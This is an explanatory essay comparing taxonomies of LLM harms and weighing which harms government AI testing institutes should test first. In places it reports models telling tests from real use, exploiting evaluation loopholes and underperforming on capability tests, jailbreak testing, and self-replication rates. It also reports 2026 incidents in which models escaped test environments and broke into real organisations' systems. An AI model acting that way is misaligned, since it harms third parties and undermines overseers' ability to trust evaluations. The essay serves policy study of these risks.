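# Categories of harm from large language models, and which ones a government testing programme should put first

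## What a harm taxonomy is and what governments test

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to write, translate, summarise and answer questions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Developers increasingly connect LLMs to tools such as web browsers, so the models can also act as agents that edit files, send messages and run programs with little supervision.

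A harm taxonomy is an organised list of the kinds of harm an AI system may cause or contribute to. Companies use these lists to write rules about what a model should refuse, and researchers use them to design tests. Since 2023 several governments have also needed them, because they now examine new models themselves and have to decide what to look for. One list could include racist text, false medical claims, biased hiring advice, help with fraud, help with nerve agents and an AI system that nobody can switch off. Testing for these harms requires different experts and equipment, and no public body has enough of either to cover them all well.

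### Hazard, harm and risk

Suppose a model sometimes gives the wrong dose for a children's painkiller. That tendency is a hazard, meaning a possible source of damage. If a parent follows the advice and the child falls seriously ill, the illness is a harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, defines the terms in much the same way.

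The risk depends on both the model and how it is used. The faulty model poses a small risk in a hospital where a pharmacist checks every dose, and a larger one as a free app that parents open in the middle of the night.

Testing a model before release mostly finds hazards. Harms appear later, in hospitals, courts and police files. Estimating a risk also requires facts about who uses the model, for what, and with which protections. Those facts are often missing, which helps explain why a model's performance on pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the world. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap".

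### The categories

Toxic content is text that insults, threatens or demeans people, such as a string of racial slurs.

Misinformation is false content, whatever the intent. A model that invents a court case in answer to a lawyer's question produces misinformation. Disinformation is false content that somebody spreads in order to deceive, such as fake news stories about a candidate's arrest. The same text can be either one, depending only on the purpose behind it.

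A decision about a person is discriminatory if it changes with a protected trait such as race or sex. For example, a model discriminates if it recommends an interview when a CV has a man's name but rejects the same CV when it has a woman's name.

Illegal advice is help with committing a crime, from fraud to violence. A script for a telephone scam aimed at pensioners would count.

Uplift with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) weapons is a far more dangerous kind of help. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the best tools they would otherwise have. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing people who have a model with people who do not. A model that repeats an encyclopaedia entry on anthrax gives no uplift, but one that enables a novice to grow a pathogen gives a great deal if the novice would have failed with a search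 engine and a textbook.

A cyberattack is a malicious attempt to get into a computer system, network or device, for example to steal or destroy information. A criminal may use a model to write harmful code, or a model working as an agent may carry out the attack itself.

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and that control is hard or impossible to regain. An example would be a model that copied itself onto computers beyond its developer's reach and kept running there.

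Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. People who worry about it usually have a specific cause in mind, such as an engineered pandemic or an extreme loss of control, so the category overlaps with others on the list.

These nine names refer to four kinds of thing: outputs, uses, abilities and outcomes. What a tester can observe depends on the kind.

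| Category | What the name refers to | What a tester can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic content | An output | The text itself |
| Misinformation | An output that conflicts with the facts | The text, checked against a reliable answer |
| Disinformation | A use of false content | Whether the model will write it on request, but not who would spread it or why |
| Discriminatory decisions | A pattern across many outputs | Differences between answers about otherwise identical people |
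| Illegal advice | An output that somebody could use for crime | Whether the model helps, and how good the help is |
| CBRNE uplift | A change in what a person is able to do | What the model knows, and how people perform with and without it |
| Cyberattack | A use of the model, or an act by it | Success at breaking into practice systems |
| Loss of control | An outcome | Abilities the outcome would require, and behaviour in staged situations |
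| Existential risk | An outcome | Nothing directly, only hazards that might lead there |

A tester can measure toxicity directly by collecting ten thousand replies and counting the toxic ones. Because nobody can run repeated trials of a catastrophe, testers have to choose a smaller, observable proxy for the outcome in the categories at the bottom of the table. The value of the test then depends on how good the proxy is.

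### Capability, propensity and safeguard tests

Testers use three main kinds of test. Capability tests measure what a model can do when somebody tries hard to get the best out of it. *Declare and Justify*, a 2024 paper on the assumptions behind such tests, sets out the procedure that developers' own safety plans imply for future models. *Declare and Justify* (2024) breaks it into five steps:

1. Identify a way in which a future AI system could cause harm.
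2. Work out which abilities would appear before the dangerous one.
3. Design tasks that stand in for those earlier abilities.
4. Try to get the model to do the tasks.
5. If it succeeds, stop development or release until precautions are good enough.

For cyberattacks, the stand-in task is often a "capture the flag" exercise. Testers hide a piece of secret text, the flag, on a practice machine, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. *Declare and Justify* points out that the procedure relies on the assumption that enough time and computing power separate the early ability from the dangerous one for testers to notice and act. If a model gained both within a single round of training, the warning would come too late.

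Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do unprompted. A model can be capable of something without being inclined to do it, which is why *AI Safety Atlas Chapter 5* (2025), part of a textbook from the French Center for AI Safety, treats capability and propensity as separate properties. A tester might give a model a programming task with a faulty marking scheme and see whether it solves the problem or exploits the fault. But the model may behave differently when it is being watched. Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it was that a model will behave well in real use. A poor score on a capability test is also weaker evidence that a model lacks the capability, since it may perform below its real ability.

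Safeguard tests measure how well a model's protections hold. Those protections include training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests and filters that block harmful questions or answers. Testers act as attackers and look for a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets past the protections. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found weaknesses in every system it tested. But for certain malicious requests, the effort experts needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40. A pass-or-fail result would have hidden that difference, which matters a good deal if most attackers have little time or skill.

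How much weight each kind of test deserves depends on the category of harm. Almost any modern model can write a slur, so for toxic content a government learns nothing new from a capability test and needs to know whether the model writes slurs in ordinary use or under pressure. For biological weapons, testers look at capability first, because weak safeguards do little damage if the model lacks the knowledge. Loss of control would require both an ability to escape oversight and some tendency to use it, and a reassuring result on one does not rule out the other.

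### What a government testing programme does

A government testing programme is a public body whose staff examine AI models, mainly the most capable ones, and tell ministers and developers what they find. The UK set up the first, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. It was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025 and sits in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Its American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and was renamed again in October 2026. According to a Royal Australian Air Force briefing, CAISI tests models for cybersecurity and national security risks before release. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, France and Australia have also created institutes.

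Testing before release begins when a developer gives a government institute early access to a model. Staff then run question sets, practice break-ins and jailbreak attempts, and report back so that the developer can fix weaknesses before the public gets the model. The AI Security Institute has described testing models both before and after release, partly because released models provide a baseline for judging new ones. It has also described one way to choose which systems to focus on, which is to look at how much computing power went into training them, since more computing power tends to produce more capable models. The institute acknowledged that this rule could miss systems that pose a risk.

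A good test result does not certify that a system is safe. When the British programme was new, techUK (2024), a trade association for technology companies, told its members that the institute did not intend its evaluations to label systems "safe" or "unsafe". It also said the institute would keep the details of its methods confidential, to prevent manipulation, and publish only selected results. Outsiders therefore see only part of such a programme's findings and can rarely check them.

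Governments often depend on developers' goodwill for access to models. The European Union is an exception, because its AI Act lets the EU AI Office demand information, evaluate models itself and have companies fined up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. In Britain, leading developers have voluntarily let AISI test models before release, but that arrangement faltered in September 2026. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model.

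The administration reversed its request within weeks, according to a Telegraph story cited by Reuters in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). So the goodwill has to come from the developer and, it seems, from its home government.

American testing is also voluntary. In August 2026 the Trump administration settled the details of voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). More than a month later, the public still could not read the framework (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

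Even with full access, a programme would have to choose which harms to test, most obviously because it has limited staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) called the American centre "tiny" and noted that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Japan's institute has employed about 23 people. Staff also cannot easily move from one type of test to another, since a microbiologist who can judge a laboratory protocol has no special skill in auditing hiring software.

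Tests take work to build and maintain. In one early exercise, AISI used more than 600 chemistry and biology questions that experts had written privately. The questions need to stay private because models can learn published ones during training, which inflates their scores. Each new field therefore needs its own experts and a private set of questions.

Computing power and time also limit testing. One set of answers shows little, because a model may answer differently on the next attempt. An agent working through a long task also uses far more computing power than a chatbot answering a question. When Anthropic reviewed its own evaluations in July 2026, it had more than 141,000 runs to check. A government institute has to test each model between receiving it and the developer's release date, then start again with the next one.

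AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, said in early 2024 that it would focus testing before release on "the areas where we add most value". This is sensible for a small body, but it differs from testing for the worst or most common harms. A government may add more value by testing for weapons knowledge, where it holds secrets that universities lack, even if rude chatbots affect far more people.

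### Happening now and measurable now

Debates about priorities often confuse whether a harm is happening now with whether anybody can measure it now, either by testing models or by counting cases. A harm can be hard to measure even when it is already happening, and it can be possible to measure the risk of one that hasn't happened yet.

Criminals already use AI for scams, blackmail and sexual images of people who never consented to them. Bengio and colleagues call such harms well documented, but found little systematic data on how common or severe they are. By contrast, the AI Security Institute has measured self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, and recorded success rates on its tests of 5% in 2023 and 60% in 2025. Testers could measure this ability when it barely existed and the loss of control it might contribute to was wholly hypothetical. The rates measure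 performance on the institute's tasks, not the probability of an escape.

Severity is a separate question, because a harm can be common and easy to count but fairly minor. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) therefore assesses both the evidence for key risks and their severity.

The answers also change, and the answer for cyberattack by AI has changed fastest. In May 2024 the AI Safety Institute published results in which several LLMs completed simple hacking challenges meant for high-school students but struggled with harder ones. A reader could fairly have classed AI cyberattack as a forecast then. By February 2026 Bengio and colleagues had cited a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and had reported that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were using AI in their operations.

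Then in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI company, during an evaluation. Anthropic searched its own records and found three similar cases (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). Its models had been working on capture-the-flag exercises with a fictional story, in test environments that should have had no internet access. They broke into the systems of three real organisations using basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. Two of the organisations said they had not noticed. According to an Axios article (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*), OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents by late September. In October a US government task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

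The July cases are relevant to loss of control but do not meet the definition, because nothing in the accounts suggests that people were unable to regain control of the models. Bengio and colleagues had judged in February that current systems lacked the capabilities for a true loss of control, and a break-in through a weak password does not overturn that judgement. The break-in does show that a model can get outside a test environment without the environment's owner knowing. Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April, and the company found them about three months later, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

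## How the main taxonomies divide up the harms

A government that wants to test language models can use an existing list of harms. The March 2026 version of *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, first published in 2024) identifies 74 documents that classify the risks of AI. The paper divides these risks into 24 kinds. The documents cover 8 of them on average, with a range from 1 to 20.

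The lists differ largely because people made them for different purposes. Researchers trying to anticipate problems can include a harm that nobody knows how to test for, but engineers grading a chatbot have to leave it out. Lawyers writing a company's terms of use include whatever the company wants to forbid, whether or not anybody has tried it.

### Lists drawn from research

Many later lists build on one from December 2021, a year after GPT-3 became widely known and a year before ChatGPT. Weidinger and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, gathered possible risks from a wide range of sources and added more from their own experience. They wanted to spot problems early enough for somebody to fix them. They sorted the risks into six areas:

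- discrimination, exclusion and toxicity, which arise when a model faithfully reproduces the unjust or abusive speech in its training data
- information hazards, where a model reveals private or dangerous information
- misinformation harms, where a model produces false or misleading text
- malicious uses, where people deliberately use a model to cause harm
- human-computer interaction harms, which come from conversing with a machine, for example by trusting it too much
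- automation, access and environmental harms, such as lost jobs and energy use

*Do-Not-Answer* (2023), a dataset of questions that a safe model should decline to answer, reused the first five areas and dropped the last. The omission makes sense because asking a chatbot questions can't show whether it is putting translators out of work. But it also means that a harm can be left off a list for reasons unrelated to its importance.

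Slattery and colleagues adapted a later version of Weidinger's list. They extracted 1,725 risks from their 74 documents, and the names of these risks were often confusing. One document used "privacy" to mean a model leaking personal details from its training data, while another used it to mean government surveillance. Slattery and colleagues classified each risk in two ways to make the risks comparable.

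Their causal scheme records how a risk comes about: whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after the system's release. Their domain scheme records the kind of hazard or harm. It has seven domains, which divide into the 24 kinds of risk:

1. Discrimination and toxicity
2. Privacy and security
3. Misinformation
4. Malicious actors and misuse
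5. Human-computer interaction
6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

Suppose a chatbot writes a false story about a bank collapsing. If the model got its facts wrong, the cause is an AI system, the outcome is unintentional and the domain is misinformation. If a fraudster asked for the story to move the bank's share price, the cause is a human, the outcome is intentional and the domain is malicious use. The first case calls for a test of the model's accuracy, and the second for a test of whether it refuses the request.

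Sorting the risks takes a good deal of judgement. Many risks come from people and AI systems acting together, which the causal scheme handles poorly, and a risk can belong to several domains at once. Slattery and colleagues did not have two people code every document independently, and they have not tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way. They also excluded documents not written in English.

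Chen, Atkinson and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Harms*, grouped harms by when they arise in a model's life. They screened 1,986 records, kept 200 papers and interviewed ten safety engineers and policymakers. Their five groups are harms before release, such as badly paid data labelling; harms from direct outputs; misuse; effects on society; and harms in particular applications such as medicine and criminal justice. This grouping separates biased text from biased decisions, which many lists do not. It has no category for weapons or loss of control, although they acknowledge that some researchers study worst cases such as biosecurity.

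The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, has a different purpose, which is to give governments an account of the evidence. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report had an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, and it makes no specific policy recommendations. The report sorts risks into three groups. Malicious use covers criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control, and systemic risks cover effects on jobs and human autonomy. The report has fewer headings than most of the other lists because it reviews the evidence under each one.

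### Lists drawn from laws and company rules

Governments and companies also list harms in their regulations and terms of use. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) combines the categories from eight government policies, from the European Union, the United States and China, with those from 16 policies by nine AI developers. The researchers read every line themselves, because a language model might have invented categories.

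The result has four levels, with 4 broad categories divided into 16, then 45, then 314 specific risks. For example, the team put two companies' rules under "advice in heavily regulated industries", one of the 45 categories. OpenAI's policy forbade tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional, and Google's policy for its Gemma models forbade unlicensed professional practice. The category is part of "operational misuses", which is part of "system and operational risks".

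The taxonomy's total of 314 risks would have been much lower, with the same harms covered, if the team had counted differently. They combined every discriminatory activity with every protected characteristic, and every kind of privacy violation with every kind of sensitive data. Discrimination, with 20 protected characteristics, accounts for 60 risks and privacy for 72, together 42% of the total.

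The choice of documents also affects what AIR 2024 covers. The team wanted prohibitions they could compare with laws, so they excluded the plans in which developers say how they will respond if a model shows dangerous abilities. Companies write about biological weapons and autonomy in most detail in those plans. The category in AIR 2024 closest to loss of control is "autonomous unsafe operation of systems", which only 6 of 13 sets of company policies discussed explicitly.

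*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* is useful, though, for comparing public and private rules. Taken together, company policies covered more categories than government policies did. Every set of company policies mentioned harassment and privacy violations, but none mentioned harm to workers' rights and job quality, although President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the American part of the comparison is now historical. European law referred to 23 of the 45 categories but attached mandatory requirements to only 7.

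China's rules were the most detailed. As of 2024, an official document on basic security requirements for generative AI services listed 31 risks that companies had to mitigate in training data and generated content, including the promotion of ethnic hatred and gender discrimination. Chinese rules also covered "disrupting social order", which appeared in no European or American rule and in the policies of only two companies, DeepSeek and Baidu, both Chinese. The team described some of China's requirements, such as those on "subverting state power", as censorship, so a government that adopts another country's list may also adopt its political priorities.

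The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its generative AI profile, AI 600-1, in July 2024 as voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use generative AI. It names 12 risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful bias, privacy, information security, environmental impacts and "confabulation", NIST's word for confident falsehoods. It does not list loss of control as a separate risk. Some of the 12, such as problems with components from suppliers, concern the organisation's management more than the model.

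The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is far narrower. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most powerful models must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks. Toxic text and biased hiring are not among the four, though the AI Act has separate rules for AI systems used in recruitment.

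### Lists built for testing chatbots

*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) divides hazards into 13 categories, seven of which were tested in the first version of the benchmark. MLCommons is a non-profit association that makes standard tests for AI and has companies and academics on its board. A working group spent ten weeks on the list, revising the definitions as it wrote and reviewed test prompts, and compared the result with 17 other taxonomies.

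The current version has 12. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, divide them as follows:

- Physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons
- Non-physical hazards: non-violent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy
- Contextual hazards, which matter in some products but not others: sexual content and specialised advice on elections, finance, health and law

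For most kinds of crime, a reply may describe the subject but must not "enable, encourage, or endorse" it. A reply could explain how a famous fraud worked, for example, but not how to commit a similar one. Such definitions let different graders reach the same verdict, and other developers can reuse them. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), a paper on small programs that detect unsafe text, still uses the 12 hazards as its base because this makes results comparable.

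The list leaves out some harms because of the same need for quick, consistent verdicts. MLCommons excludes bias because each test consists of one question and one reply, and bias may show only in a longer exchange or across repeated ones. Graders also don't check whether medical advice is accurate, only whether it carries a disclaimer, so a chatbot that gave the wrong dose of a children's painkiller could pass if it also told the parent to consult a doctor.

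*Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes a list of 12 risks that Singapore's Government Technology Agency built for its own chatbots, divided into three groups. Undesirable content covers hate, insults, sexual content, violence, self-harm and other misconduct. Specialised advice covers law, finance and medicine, where people might act on a government chatbot's answer because they trust its authority. Political content covers domestic politics, foreign affairs and policies on race or religion, and is included because the public service is supposed to be apolitical.

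Two of the agency's rules are worth borrowing. It splits a category only when the parts need different remedies, and it ties definitions to national law where possible. It also decided to concentrate on present-day harms because, in its view, existential risk offers little practical guidance to somebody building a chatbot. That is reasonable for an agency checking its own products, but a national institute must still decide what to look for in a new and more capable model. Goh and colleagues say their tests should complement developers' evaluations of the underlying models, not replace them.

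According to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), Singapore's January 2026 framework has a different list of harms for AI agents: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. None of these is a type of text. If an agent deleted a hospital's appointment records but replied politely, a test of its replies alone would find nothing wrong.

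### Where the lists overlap

The table below compares six lists. "Present" means a category or its definition names the harm. "Partial" means the list covers only part of the harm, or the harm would fall under a broader heading.

| Category | MIT AI Risk Repository | AIR 2024 | AILuminate | EU code of practice | Singapore agency | LLM Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic content | Present | Present | Partial | Absent | Present | Present |
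| Misinformation | Present | Partial | Partial | Absent | Partial | Present |
| Disinformation | Present | Present | Partial | Partial | Partial | Present |
| Discriminatory decisions | Present | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present |
| Illegal advice | Present | Present | Present | Absent | Present | Partial |
| CBRNE uplift | Present | Present | Present | Partial | Partial | Absent |
| Cyberattack | Present | Present | Present | Present | Partial | Partial |
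| Loss of control | Present | Partial | Absent | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Existential risk | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Some of the partial entries reflect small differences in wording. The MLCommons list counts text as hateful only if it demeans people for sensitive personal characteristics, so a reply insulting people for their profession would not count. Its defamation category covers only false statements that damage a living person's reputation. The EU code leaves out explosives.

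The two lists for testing chatbots both omit discriminatory decisions and loss of control, neither of which a tester can find in a single reply. The EU code's coverage is nearly the opposite. Of the MLCommons list and the code's four named risks, only the first covers defamation and only the second covers self-replication, so a government that adopted just one of them would leave one of these harms untested.

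None of these six lists has a separate category for existential risk. The MIT repository comes closest with "mass harm". Most of the lists classify sources of harm rather than outcomes, so its absence does not mean that existential risk was considered and rejected.

### One dangerous answer, filed many ways

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a leaflet, and it produces propaganda that urges readers to attack an ethnic minority and includes instructions for a home-made explosive. All the main taxonomies cover at least part of this answer, but they classify it differently and would lead to different tests.

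| List | Where the answer belongs | Test that would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues | Information hazards, toxicity and malicious uses | Separate checks for dangerous information and hateful text |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Weapons and mass harm, and toxic content; caused intentionally by a human after release | None specified, but both subjects need one |
| AIR 2024 | Violence and extremism | Prompts about each specific risk under that heading |
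| AILuminate | Violent crimes, hate and perhaps indiscriminate weapons | A single prompt, with the reply graded as acceptable or not |
| NIST profile | Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Attempts to provoke the model into producing such content |
| EU code of practice | Harmful manipulation, if the propaganda is on a large scale; no named risk covers the explosive | A test of mass persuasion, and none for the explosive unless the developer identifies it as a further risk |
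| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use, but outside the section on biological and chemical weapons | None, since the report reviews evidence |
| Chinese security requirements | Promotion of ethnic hatred, among others | Adversarial questions before release |
| Singapore agency | Hate speech and illegal activities, both at the more serious of two levels | Prompts in local English, with a refusal counting as a pass |
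| LLM Harms | Extremist content; no category for the instructions | A check on whether the model writes propaganda |

The MLCommons entry is uncertain because its weapons category gives cluster munitions as the example of a high-yield explosive. A home-made device may fit better under violent crimes, which include terrorism. This doesn't affect the overall grade, because graders only decide whether the reply is unacceptable under any category. But each hazard's grade depends on the prompt's category. If a tester had written the prompt to provoke hate, the bomb instructions would count as a failure on hate and would not affect the weapons grade. Ghosh and colleagues list this among the benchmark's limitations.

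The category the answer is filed under also determines which expert sees it. An extremism specialist would judge whether the leaflet was likely to persuade anybody. An explosives specialist would ask whether the instructions worked, and whether a novice could have found better ones with a search engine. None of the chatbot tests in the table covers that last question, because useless and effective instructions get the same mark on a refusal test. A programme with separate teams for weapons and harmful content would need to send the answer to both, or agree in advance which team deals with it.

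### What counting categories can show

Comparing documents is a good way to find gaps. More than 75% of the documents in the MIT repository cover failures and limitations of AI systems, and a similar share cover socioeconomic and environmental harm. A government that leaves either category off its own list should at least have a reason. Only 7% of the documents mention risks from several AI systems interacting, and only 3% mention the welfare of AI systems.

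The count does not show how large a harm is. Slattery and colleagues did not record the likelihood or severity of any of their 1,725 risks, and they say that someone should now assess both. A rarely listed risk may be trivial, or it may be new. The lists are also not independent. The MIT repository, *Do-Not-Answer* and Chen and colleagues all drew on Weidinger's work, so some of their agreement comes from that shared source and adds little evidence for the categories they have in common.

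Counts of research have the same weakness, and the available figures are rough. Chen and colleagues estimate that about 60% of their papers dealt with direct outputs such as bias, toxicity and false statements, 50% with misuse and security, 30% with effects on society and 25% with particular applications. The figures add up to more than 100% because the groups overlap, but they are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which mentions 40 studies of direct outputs and 30 of misuse in a collection of 200. The ranking may well be right, but the percentages deserve little weight. They also count papers about a harm, which do not necessarily contain a test for it.

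None of these documents gives the number of tests available for each category, but a few figures offer some idea. MLCommons first tested seven categories: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, weapons, self-harm and hate. It left privacy, defamation and specialised advice for later. Its current benchmark has 1,000 practice prompts and 1,000 official prompts for each hazard, so defamation gets as many as weapons of mass destruction. This equal split is a test design choice that makes scores easier to compare. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) turns the 314 risks of AIR 2024 into a test with the same four levels, including all the combinations of privacy and discrimination.

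There are many tests for harmful text in general. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification*, a 2026 paper on detecting unsafe text, lists more than a dozen public datasets of dangerous requests, jailbreaks and abusive conversations. Anyone who can write a question and judge the reply can add to them. Tests of weapons uplift need laboratories or volunteers, and tests of autonomy need secure computers on which an agent can work for hours, so there would be fewer of these tests even if every government thought those harms more important than harmful text.

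## The case for testing immediate risks first, and the case against

Tests for harmful text are much easier to set up than tests for help with weapons or loss of control, so some people think a government should begin with harms that are already happening and that it knows how to measure. A 2023 Nature editorial put this view bluntly in its title, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

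Opponents argue that a government should spend much of its effort on harms that have not happened yet. People often call these harms speculative, but that word covers both a terrorist using a chatbot to grow a pathogen and a superintelligent machine escaping all human control, and somebody can worry about the first while dismissing the second. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) complain that both sides switch between "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" without defining them.

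### An official ranking

The UK House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee defined its terms and ranked the risks in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). The committee took evidence from 41 expert witnesses and asked what LLMs were likely to do over the next three years.

The committee put four security risks first: cyberattacks, terrorism, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and false information. It expected their effects to range from "minor" to "moderate", which on the government's scale means up to 200 deaths. Catastrophic risks, meaning more than 1,000 deaths in the UK and tens of billions of pounds in damage, came next. The committee judged these unlikely within three years but would not rule them out. It called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" and said they must not distract from more immediate priorities. It thought it highly likely that no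 such risk would materialise within a decade.

The committee's advice on testing followed a different order. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, had told members that there were no agreed warning signs for an AI catastrophe, although there are for pandemics. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot". It asked the AI Safety Institute to publish an assessment of the routes to catastrophe, with warning indicators, "as an immediate priority". It also wanted better assessments of discrimination and bias. A government can think a catastrophe unlikely and still want to study it early, because it has so little evidence for that judgement.

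The three-year forecast runs until early 2027 and has held so far, since no LLM has caused deaths in Britain on anything like that scale. The committee's account of what models could do has held up less well. It cited research suggesting that AI agents could not yet move around the internet and carry out sophisticated attacks semi-autonomously. In the break-ins of 2026, models got into real organisations' systems, though not always by sophisticated means.

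### Certain victims and possible ones

The simplest reason to start with immediate harms is that they already have victims. If a model marks down a woman's CV, she loses the interview whether or not anyone ever uses an LLM to build a weapon. Because such harms have already occurred, nobody has to estimate their probability, and money spent on preventing more of them is unlikely to go on an imaginary danger.

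The usual reply is that the severity of a possible harm can outweigh its low probability. In *Big bang, low bar*, a response to the Nature editorial, the philosopher Price (2024) states that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. Hospital emergency departments already follow this principle when they treat many people with indigestion as possible heart patients, because sending home one person who is having a heart attack is much worse than doing several unnecessary tests.

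Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000 launches, while the NASA engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the real risk at about 1 in 100. For AI that might threaten the whole species, Price suggests a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk, which is the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights. People who want to set the risk aside would then have to show that it is below that limit, and Price doubts that anyone can.

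This reasoning has a weakness known as Pascal's mugging. If a large enough disaster can outweigh any improbability, anyone can demand money by describing a sufficiently terrible one. Price accepts the point in general but says it does not apply here, because the probabilities that experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. His answer therefore depends on how reliable those estimates are. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil* that such estimates are not meaningful, since there is no past data to calibrate them. Experts also disagree about what to fear. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that only 27% of experts placed even the most commonly chosen risk among their top three concerns.

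Price's principle is also limited to which risks a government may not ignore, while a testing programme must decide how many staff each risk should get. A programme with one biologist and thirty auditors of hiring software would satisfy the principle, because it would not be ignoring biological weapons.

### Harms that are easy to measure

Another argument for testing immediate harms first is that testers can measure many of them directly. Tests for help with weapons and for loss of control rely on proxies, and a bad proxy may falsely reassure ministers or alarm them needlessly.

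Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that this would steer governments towards whatever researchers find easy to study. Their example is bias, an immediate harm. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult a demographic group, and testers can easily check this. But models with this training still show subtler biases in the words and ideas they associate with different people. A programme that ranked harms by how well it could measure them would neglect some present harms as well as future ones.

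An easy test can also measure the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues, which found that many benchmarks meant to measure how harmless a model is mostly reflected its general ability. A developer could therefore raise a model's safety score by making it more capable, which a government would not want to reward.

Public money may be best spent on tests that don't exist yet. Chatbot makers have their own reasons to test for slurs, which embarrass them and drive away customers. They have much less reason to pay for a test whose main possible result is that they can't release their product. The government's paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, which the House of Lords committee cited, noted that the market gives developers little incentive to provide safeguards.

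That doesn't guarantee that a government can build them. OpenAI told the same committee that scientific measurement of the risks from the most advanced systems was still "nascent". A programme could spend several years building a test for loss of control that nobody trusts, when it could have spent that time finding and fixing biased hiring tools. It seems sensible to fund some work on missing tests and to stop funding those that fail to improve.

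### How much evidence a government needs first

This disagreement is part of a wider one about "evidence-based AI policy". In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that "highly committal" policies should be based on risks that meet a high standard of evidence. They also asked for research on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what people could already do with existing technology.

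Politicians made similar arguments. When Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risk in 2024, he said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models.

Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is essential, but they think a high standard of evidence can be self-defeating, because the evidence may never appear without rules that make companies share information. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, for example by banning a product, from process regulation, which governs how they do it, for example by making them register a model, assess its risks or report incidents. They think limited evidence can be a reasonable argument for delaying a ban, but is a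 reason to introduce process rules sooner.

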